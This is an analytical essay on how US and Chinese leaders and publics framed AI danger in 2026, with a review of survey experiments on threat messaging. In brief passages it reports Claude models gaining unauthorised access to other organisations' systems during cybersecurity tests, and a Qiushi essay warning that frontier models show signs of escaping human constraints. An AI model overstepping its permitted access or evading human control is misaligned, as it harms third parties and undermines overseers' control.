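Amodei treated China as both a danger and a necessary partner. He wrote that if companies like his refused to build AI, they might leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that he also said democracies should slow down only as far as they can while keeping their companies' lead over China. In November, Amodei (2026) described his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

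That condition limits how much time democracies could gain by themselves. Suppose American companies are L months ahead and slow down to a fraction r of the Chinese pace. Chinese companies then close the gap by (1 − r) months every month and draw level after L/(1 − r) months. By then American companies have fallen behind their old schedule by

(1 − r) × L/(1 − r) = L months.

However sharply the Americans slow down, they gain at most as much time as their lead, which most estimates from mid-2026 put at three to eight months. To get the year or two that Amodei wants, China would have to slow down too, or chip controls would have to lengthen the lead. This limit may be slightly too pessimistic, because some Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and would progress more slowly if those models did.

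In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted more than he showed about the danger of a Chinese lead. He asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also doubts that a small advantage in models would bring military domination, because factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

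Sam Altman and Elon Musk, Amodei's main competitors, both responded favourably to his essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026). *Republicans Are Paralyzed on AI, Met With Boos, and Slipping in Polls* (Rubin 2026), a column hostile to Trump, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Altman suggested OpenAI might delay selling shares to the public so that it could focus on safety. Delaying the sale would be expensive, so it would be much better evidence that Altman was worried than praise for a competitor's essay.

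Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but he does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, with two consecutive profitable quarters and its own share sale in preparation. A shared limit on the pace of development would suit a company in that position even if its chief executive was sincere. Amodei also has critics who worry more about AI than he does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

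### Trump's reply

When asked on Sunday 13 September about slowing down AI or tightening regulation, Trump said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who predicted things that would not happen. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) reports that on Monday Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He therefore blamed China and the critics of AI, but not the companies building it.

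His promise to "put guardrails" in place was not quite consistent with his claim of a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave a milder version of the same answer. He accepted that AI needed safety measures to stop it running out of control, but said that Congress would not lead the way and that losing the American edge to China would be a "national security threat". Securitisation theory describes this kind of claim, although Johnson used it to argue against new rules and not for emergency powers.

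Some commentators agreed with the president. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, wrote that Trump's instincts on technology are quite often correct. The title is fair to only half of Amodei's plan, since Amodei also wanted to keep the American lead and the chip controls that help preserve it.

Two weeks later Trump gave the companies a small part of what Amodei had requested. On 29 September the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports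 that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Amodei later wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. But the White House was still relying on voluntary promises from the industry whose fears Trump had just called a hoax.

### Republicans who disagreed

A few Republican candidates took a different position before the November midterm elections, when surveys showed that many voters were uneasy about AI. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, appealed to national security, as Trump's allies did, but he used it to argue for slower development. He wanted a "national security framework" for AI and time for "the government and its partners" to catch up. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports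 that he also wanted to stop new data centres in Michigan for a year.

Other Republicans differed from Trump on narrower questions. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for the utilities they use. Ken Paxton, the candidate in Texas, campaigned on his lawsuits against social media companies and wanted to restrict how chatbots interact with children, but he took no position on the risks Amodei had described.

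Democrats tried to exploit the disagreement. Abdul El-Sayed, who was running against Rogers, said Rogers would put Trump's wishes ahead of voters', and Rogers did not publicly respond. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico wanted comprehensive federal rules and tighter export controls on chips. Voters could therefore hear a Republican calling for a slowdown and a Democrat calling for a harder line on China. If leaders' cues shape opinion, these mixed messages should make the gap between the parties narrower than Trump's posts alone would.

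### Beijing's reply

On the Monday of Trump's "hoax" post, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. State media compared Amodei's approach to a "Cold War playbook".

Trump objected to the plan's slowdown, which might let China catch up, while Beijing objected to its condition that American companies stay ahead. Both objections have some merit. A slowdown would reduce the American lead if China continued at full speed, and a plan that keeps chips from China while asking for its cooperation offers Beijing little in return. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages".

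Unlike Trump, Chinese officials and state media did not deny that the technology was dangerous. They said everyone shared the risks, and that the American desire to win was making them worse. But all the examples of dangerous behaviour in Chen's Global Times article come from the United States. It mentions four incidents in which Claude models got unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. It describes China as developing its technology and its rules in parallel.

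Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed those problems themselves, which gave Chinese state media material to use. No Chinese developer had published similar information about itself. Trump, in turn, discussed the danger of losing to China but left out the incidents at American companies. Each government placed the main danger outside its own AI programme, and each pointed to something real. Chinese companies are competing with American ones, and American models have broken into other people's systems.

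### The Chinese debate about *anquan*

In September 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* The answer depends partly on translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. English speakers usually use "AI safety" for preventing accidents and loss of control, and "AI security" for stopping hackers, thieves and hostile states. A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may mean either or both. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "safety" in the headline and "security risks" just below, probably both for *anquan*.

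*Anquan* also has a political meaning. Since 2014, Xi Jinping's doctrine of "comprehensive national security" has covered subjects from the economy to the environment. Its foundation is political security, which above all means the Communist Party's hold on power. Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, put political security first in a September 2026 essay on AI. On that view, a chatbot that spreads criticism of the Party is unsafe even if it works exactly as its developer intended.

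Chinese rules already reflect this priority. A 2024 technical standard for generative AI lists 31 risks that companies should check for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A Chinese developer that passes an *anquan* test may have shown mainly that its model avoids forbidden political content.

Chen Yixin's essay is weak evidence that Chinese leaders care only about censorship. His ministry exists to protect the Party from spies and subversion, so he would probably put political security first on almost any subject. Concern for political security also overlaps with concern about AI that nobody controls, which a party that wants to control everything has good reason to fear.

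In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a more alarming essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Two similar concerns had led Amodei to call for a slowdown. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

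China specialists had disagreed about this for years. In 2023 Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China was especially likely to cause an AI disaster, partly because of how its government had handled earlier accidents. In 2024 Sheehan argued that concern about catastrophic AI risks was growing among Chinese scientists and officials. The *Qiushi* essay supports Sheehan on what the Party is willing to discuss, but it does not refute Drexel and Kelley, because a government that sincerely fears losing control of AI could still hide an accident.

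### The "Super Intelligence" dialogue

The two governments were already discussing AI talks before Amodei's essay. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that Washington had made no similar statement. Fudan University (2026) called the prospects for cooperation "promising", while the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve. Trump also said after the visit that when he raised cyberattacks with Xi, Xi brought up American ones.

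Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked with Chinese officials about a channel for AI incidents on the weekend of 19 September, less than a week after Trump's "hoax" post. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described that weekend's wider economic talks as candid and constructive. Xi then came to Washington for a state visit.

According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the United States and China established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Beijing, which had been the first to announce a dialogue in May, did not immediately comment this time, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

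The term "super intelligence" makes the talks sound more dramatic than they are. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump wanted it to replace "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The two sides agreed to use his term. A "super intelligence" incident could therefore involve an ordinary AI system, and the term does not show that either government expects machines far more capable than people.

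Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for a call or what each side would have to tell the other. The disclosure rules matter because reporting an accident may also reveal how a country's most advanced systems work. A week after the summit, Trump was still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

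On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China would keep competing but should work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue would involve sharing methods for testing AI and setting up a direct channel for alerts. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

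The leaders' November meeting took place on the 19th in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi urged the two countries to deal with AI risks together and keep the technology under human control. At the wider summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

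The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers far more decisions but may require less human control, since an officer who quickly approves a machine's list of targets has arguably taken part.

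The promise also resembles the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, one of the limits that Anthropic had refused to drop from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon had objected mainly to a supplier imposing that limit, so Trump could accept the principle from Xi without conceding the argument to Amodei. But the agreement makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's concern as merely "woke".

The friendly meeting did not settle the dispute over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while still disagreeing about AI chips and export controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule that took effect the same day requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile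 truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improved relations.

### Competition, distrust and private worry

Competition explains most of what the two governments did. Trump and Johnson both cited the American lead as a reason for caution about regulation, and Washington tightened chip controls in the same week as a friendly summit. Beijing's complaint was also about who would be ahead. An incident channel is consistent with this, because even rivals have reason to prevent accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons.

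Distrust of the companies probably mattered less. Trump's government had been quarrelling with Anthropic for more than a year, which surely made Amodei's warning less welcome. But Trump dismissed the call even though Altman and Musk supported it too. He then let the companies police themselves, which suggests he didn't think them generally dishonest, though he may have distrusted their warnings while trusting their engineers. Chinese officials had a more specific reason for suspicion, since Anthropic had refused to serve Chinese-owned companies and Amodei openly wanted to keep China behind.

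Some American officials were more worried than Trump sounded. In June the Commerce Department had made Anthropic withdraw two models over fears of misuse, and Bessent spent the week after Trump's post preparing for serious AI incidents. He discussed that work in public, so officials do not seem to have been hiding their fears. They may have disagreed with the president, or the administration may have deliberately divided the work, with Trump reassuring voters while others planned for accidents. The Chinese leadership's worries were also public once *Qiushi* had printed them.

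Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on its own developers in exchange for a limit on the other's. Sharing testing methods, as Bessent described, would also be a concession, though a smaller one, because a good test can reveal what a country's models can do and where their safeguards fail. A government that cared only about winning would have little reason to share such methods.

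## Experiments with messages about foreign rivals and party politics

Trump and Chinese state media both told their audiences that the main danger from AI lay abroad. A poll can't easily show whether such messages change anyone's mind, because people who hear them often already differ from those who don't. Suppose a news channel warns about China, and 70 percent of its viewers call Chinese AI the main danger, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. If 65 percent of the viewers would have said so without watching, watching the channel accounts for only 5 points of the 20-point gap.

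In symbols, let Y₁ be a person's opinion after hearing a message, Y₀ the same person's opinion without it, and E an average. A poll compares people who heard the message with people who didn't, which gives

E[Y₁ | heard] − E[Y₀ | not heard] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | heard] + (E[Y₀ | heard] − E[Y₀ | not heard]).

The part in round brackets is the difference that would have existed without the message. When researchers decide at random who gets the message, that difference is zero apart from chance, so the rest is the effect of the message.

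RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, among 2,000 Americans, those who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND took this to suggest that the worry came from broader views of China and not from fears about AI. That may be right, but the poll doesn't establish the cause. The analysis adjusted only for sex, education and age, and some respondents could have picked up the worry from a politician's speech about AI without knowing much about the technology.

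### Three messages about an arms race

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported an early experiment with messages about an AI race. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the study in June 2018. All participants read that leading analysts believed a US–China AI arms race was beginning. About a quarter, chosen at random, read nothing more, and the others read one of three short articles.

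The nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The war-risk article said the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity" article described the danger in the same words but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared a disaster for civilisation but thought researchers could also create AI for the good of the world.

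Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The mean scores below are calculated from the published percentages and exclude people who answered "I don't know".

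| Article | Participants | Agree with investing (%) | Mean score, investing | Agree with cooperating (%) | Mean score, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49.4 | 0.62 | 48.5 | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8 | 0.54 | 45.9 | 0.44 |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1 | 0.43 | 50.3 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7 | 0.61 | 51.2 | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk article had a statistically significant effect, and only on support for military investment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's online chapter on the experiment, reports that the article reduced agreement by 27 percent. The share of respondents who agreed fell by only 3 percentage points, so this does not mean that about a quarter of supporters changed their minds. The mean score fell from 0.62 to 0.43, or by about 31 percent, so the 27 percent figure is probably a similar ratio calculated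 slightly differently.

Such a ratio means little, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the mean would fall from 3.62 to 3.43, or by 5 percent. The article's effect is clearer as a drop in support of about 0.19 points on a scale four points wide, or a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

Even this small effect could be due to chance. A rough test on the published answers gives about a 2 percent probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference. But the experiment included six comparisons with the group that read no article, which raises the probability of at least one such result to around one in ten. The Hawking article described the danger in identical words and hardly changed support for investment. Musk's mention of a world war may explain why the results for the two articles differed,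 or the difference may be due to chance.

The nationalist article did not increase support for the investment it recommended. However, the experiment can't show that the race narrative has no effect, because even the people who weren't given an article had just read that an arms race was beginning. It tested only whether one more message made a difference.

The answers to the two statements had a correlation of only −0.05, where −1 would mean that people who strongly favoured one policy always opposed the other. Support for military investment was therefore almost unrelated to support for cooperation. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 among people who had read the war-risk article, which is still very weak. A question that made people choose between racing and cooperating would have wrongly split them into two opposing camps.

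Zhang and Dafoe also randomly asked participants to rate either American or Chinese AI research. Of those asked about American research, 46 percent rated it above average or the best in the world, compared with 52 percent of those asked about Chinese research. Americans in 2018 apparently did not look down on Chinese AI, although thinking highly of a rival's ability could make the rival more frightening.

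### Weapons that a rival is building

A 2025 Gallup survey seems to show a much larger effect of foreign competition. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. In a scenario where another country was developing them, support rose to 53 percent, and strong support roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 percent. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May for the Special Competitive Studies Project. The headline mentions China, but Axios describes the scenario as involving another country in general.

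Gallup changed a condition within its survey rather than giving a message to a random half of the sample. The 14-point rise shows that some people's support depends on what rivals do, which is a reasonable position for anyone who believes in deterrence. It doesn't show that a speech about Chinese weapons would raise support by 14 points. Gallup told respondents to assume that the rival's weapons existed, whereas people who hear a speech must first decide whether to believe the speaker. Respondents may also have taken the added condition as a hint that their answer should change.

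Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a randomised experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, but the type of opponent had no significant effect. Since everyone read about some enemy, this doesn't contradict Gallup's finding that people care whether a rival has the weapons at all.

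*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small pilot that randomised a story about a Chinese AI breakthrough. Forty-two people from a Telegram channel estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation. About half first imagined being an American president whose advisers reported the breakthrough. The title suggests that the story made cooperation seem more likely, but with about 21 people in each group, the pilot could reliably detect only effects of around 0.9 standard deviations or more, about five times the effect of Musk's warning.

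### Reminders of American sanctions in China

In China, a message about rivalry with the United States seems to have made people more willing to share personal data with domestic companies. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025) reports an online experiment with Chinese internet users. The researchers reminded some participants of the US–China competition in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then asked how willing participants were to share personal data with private companies, the central government and local government.

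The reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies. The increase was more likely among men and people with a university education. Lee and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of nationalism, but they randomised only the reminders, so this explanation is less certain than the effect. The reminders also strengthened the belief that Chinese companies need data to compete in AI. Someone who wants those companies to do well could decide on reflection to share data with them, without feeling more nationalistic.

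The result is relevant to threat perception because people also worry about domestic companies that collect personal data. If a reminder of foreign pressure makes people more willing to trust such a company with their data, talk of a race may protect domestic developers from scrutiny even when it doesn't mention them. Zuckerberg made a similar connection in 2018, when he cited Chinese competition as senators questioned him about privacy. But the participants only said what they would share, and nobody asked them whether Chinese companies or the United States posed the greater danger.

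### The same warning from Biden, Trump or experts

In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu tested whether a warning about China brings Republicans and Democrats closer together. They recruited 4,006 Americans and analysed the 3,334 who identified with or leaned towards one of the two parties. A control group read no warning. The others read that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War, and that China was building a world-class military, stealing technology and subsidising its companies. The researchers randomly attributed the warning to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or non-partisan experts.

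Participants then rated four policies on a five-point scale. The table shows how much each warning raised support compared with the control group. Most differences below about 0.18 could easily be due to chance.

| Policy | Republicans: Biden | Republicans: Trump | Republicans: experts | Democrats: Biden | Democrats: Trump | Democrats: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More military spending | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
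| Less scientific exchange with China | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Much less trade with China | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Subsidies for strategic industries | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Warnings about a foreign threat did not reliably bring Republicans and Democrats closer together. In the control group, Republicans supported restricting scientific exchange more than Democrats did, by 0.49 points. Biden's warning reduced that gap to 0.20 because it moved Democrats much more than Republicans. The experts' warning reduced the gap on trade from 0.40 to 0.14. These were the only statistically significant changes in the party gap among twelve comparisons, and only the change on scientific exchange remained significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' ideology and other characteristics. Trump's warning increased the gap on military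 spending from 0.40 to 0.53, but this change was not statistically significant.

The experiment also tested whether the same warning had a different effect coming from Trump or Biden. Averaged over the four policies, Trump's warning raised Republicans' support by 0.20 points and Biden's raised it by 0.10. Among Democrats, Biden's warning raised support by 0.21 points and Trump's by 0.16. Each party responded slightly more to its own side, as Zaller's model predicts, but the differences are small and could be due to chance. In Cohen's welfare experiment, by contrast, changing which party supported a programme shifted people's ratings of it by more than 2 points on a seven-point scale.

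One likely reason is that both parties already distrusted China, which fits Guisinger and Saunders's finding that a messenger's party matters less when the parties' supporters hold similar views. No warning from the other party's president lowered support for any of the policies. This suggests that a president of either party could somewhat raise support for policies against China. A president's attack on an American developer might divide people more, but the experiment did not test that.

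### Party and country labels on a chatbot

Two experiments from 2026 measure whether people accept a chatbot's arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed the belief in three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

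Before the conversation, a random quarter of participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI models can be biased, without mentioning a political direction, and that developers try to correct this. The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards sources on the other party's side. Half of this last group saw a stronger version, which also described Sam Altman's possible political ties and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Trump, and Republicans with former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

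Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 percent. The plausible range for the stronger warning's reduction is 16 to 40 percent. These percentages are more meaningful than the one from the arms-race experiment because zero here means the conversation changed nothing. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief also fell, from 34.4 percent without a warning to 22.1 percent with the stronger one.

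The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, so neither party was clearly more prone to distrust a chatbot that seemed to belong to the other side. In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. The stronger warning also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots in general, by 0.10 standard deviations, so a partisan attack on one developer may harm the reputation of others.

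People were persuaded less after a partisan warning than after the neutral one, which suggests that the party mattered and not just the mention of bias. But no group read that ChatGPT favoured its own party, so the experiment can't show whether that would have made people more trusting. It also measured beliefs about economics, not about which developers are dangerous. Someone may reject a chatbot's view of rent control because OpenAI seems to support a party they oppose, without thinking OpenAI is more dangerous than Google.

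In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) randomised the nationality that participants were told an AI developer had. In April 2026, 403 Americans chatted with a supposedly new AI model. Some read that an American company had developed it and called it DiscoveryAI, while others read that a Chinese company had developed it and called it ZhengheAI. Everyone actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against their position on whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or on whether social media makes people stupid.

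Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a scale from 0 to 100, from 25.4 to 35.8, and the country label made no detectable difference. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages that participants wrote insulted the chatbot or its origin, and these came about equally from the two groups. Before the conversation, the label did lower trust in the Chinese model's good intentions and honesty, by 0.26 standard deviations, but participants thought it just as competent as the American one.

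This difference in trust is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring which developers people see as a threat. The only evidence participants had about either company was a short, flattering description, identical except for the name and country. They doubted the intentions behind the Chinese model but not its ability. Benchmarks that compare American and Chinese developers can't measure those intentions. The doubt need not be prejudice, because the Chinese government can pressure a Chinese company.

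The two chatbot experiments don't show that Americans now respond more to party than to nationality. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people outright that the chatbot was biased against their side, while Liu and colleagues only named a country and praised the product. Liu and colleagues' experiment was also smaller and could have missed a moderate effect. Its results for self-reported opinions rule out only differences above about 0.28 standard deviations, and the stronger partisan warning had an effect of roughly 0.24. However, when a language model rated the opinions in participants' messages, the results ruled out differences above 0.20.

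Liu and colleagues also left out 40 people who could not remember the model's name or country. That left 181 people in the American condition and 222 in the Chinese one. If people forgot an American label more easily than a Chinese one, the two groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomised a message about the AI race or a party leader's position and then asked who poses the danger from AI. Some studies come close. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 60 percent of American voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo about the moral duties of people who build AI, and 44 percent agreed with one by the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people. The statements differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the speaker from that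 of the words. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) compares Chinese users' trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT, but the two differ in much more than nationality. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varies the aims and level of regulation but not the source of the threat.

Two trials registered in 2026 don't fill the gap either. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people educational videos about economics and then ask about regulation and redistribution. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, planned to recruit 600 to 800 people and ask some of them to think about their economic or cultural group before dividing $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. Wang's trial could show whether group identity affects which consequences people care about, but not whom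 they blame.

A direct test could give each participant a short profile of a fictional developer and randomly vary three details: its safety record, its home country and whether a leader of the participant's own party has called it dangerous. Participants would then rate how dangerous it is. A simple model of the rating is

D = α + βS + γP + δN,

where S is 1 for a bad safety record, P is 1 if the party leader has given a warning, and N is 1 for a Chinese company. A large β would point to the facts and a large γ to the leader's influence. Since nationality also carries information about laws and oversight, some profiles could state that the developer accepts the same outside audits whichever country it comes from. If δ shrank, people had probably been reacting partly to missing information about oversight.

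To test the effect of the race narrative, a random half of the participants would read a passage about competition with China, and the control group would read nothing about a race. Everyone would then divide 100 points of blame among domestic companies, foreign developers and governments, their own government, and the competition itself. Unlike a forced-choice question, this would let people express several views at once.

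An experiment would need about 1,400 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two equal groups. It would need about 5,600 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between a message's effects on Republicans and on Democrats. An experiment as small as the one on chatbot nationality would probably miss both.

Even a large experiment could underestimate the influence of politics. Americans have heard about an AI race with China for years, so one more message may barely change their views, even if earlier ones changed them a great deal. An experiment may also exaggerate the effect of a single message, because participants have to read it and answer immediately, while most people skim past political messages or soon forget them. Researchers could reduce these problems by using a claim few people have heard and questioning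 the same people again a month later.

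## What opinion surveys show in the United States and abroad

Reports on AI polls often treat four separate questions as one: which country leads in AI, whether leading matters, who is dangerous, and what people would give up for safety. Someone can think China is ahead, care little about it, distrust Silicon Valley more than the Chinese government, and still oppose a slowdown because they like using ChatGPT. Pollsters often ask about leadership and safety but rarely about who is dangerous, so readers can easily mistake a wish to beat China for fear of China.

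### Who leads and whether it matters

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that American adults were three times as likely to say China is ahead of the United States in AI as to say the reverse, based on a June survey of 3,488 people. The figures are percentages, and each party includes people who lean towards it.

| Answer | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
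|---|---|---|---|
| China is more advanced | 36 | 30 | 43 |
| The United States is more advanced | 12 | 17 | 9 |
| They are about equal | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| Not sure | 33 | 33 | 32 |
| Extremely or very important that the US leads | 43 | 54 | 34 |
| Not too or not at all important | 22 | 14 | 29 |

Benchmarks put American models some months ahead, but only about one American in eight agrees. The others aren't necessarily all wrong, because Pew asked about "developing AI" in general and some people may have been thinking of robots or factories.

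Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead, but 20 points less likely to consider American leadership extremely or very important. If people wanted to lead because they feared falling behind, the pattern should have been reversed. Perhaps Republicans value national strength more, or perhaps both answers partly reflect how people feel about the country under Trump. The age gap was even larger, with 56 percent of adults aged 65 and over considering leadership that important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

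The choice of scale can make the same opinion look strong or lukewarm. In RAND's survey from spring 2025, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and RAND concluded that the public's answer to whether AI was a must-win competition was "a resounding yes". Pew's 43 percent looks much less enthusiastic, but adding the 34 percent who told Pew that leading was somewhat important brings the total to 77 percent, close to RAND's. It is easy to say that one's country should lead, and neither RAND nor Pew asked people what they would sacrifice for it.

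### Who is dangerous

Pollsters have asked about one or two possible sources of AI danger at a time. No published survey seems to have asked which of American companies, the American government and the Chinese government poses the greatest danger from AI.

RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and 38 percent chose 10 out of 10. It didn't ask the same about a careless American company. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 52 percent of voters considered Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future, while 47 percent chose big government. In 2019, only 35 percent had chosen technology companies, and 58 percent the government. The same person could easily have told RAND they feared China and told Fox they feared Big Tech, since neither survey asked people to compare the two.

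Trust in companies is generally low. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Republicans were the most trusting political group, which fits the party's traditional sympathy for business, although Trump has quarreled with one AI company.

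Trust in the government to regulate AI has followed party politics more closely. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* summarises a Pew survey in which 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party more doubtful of the government's ability to regulate AI.

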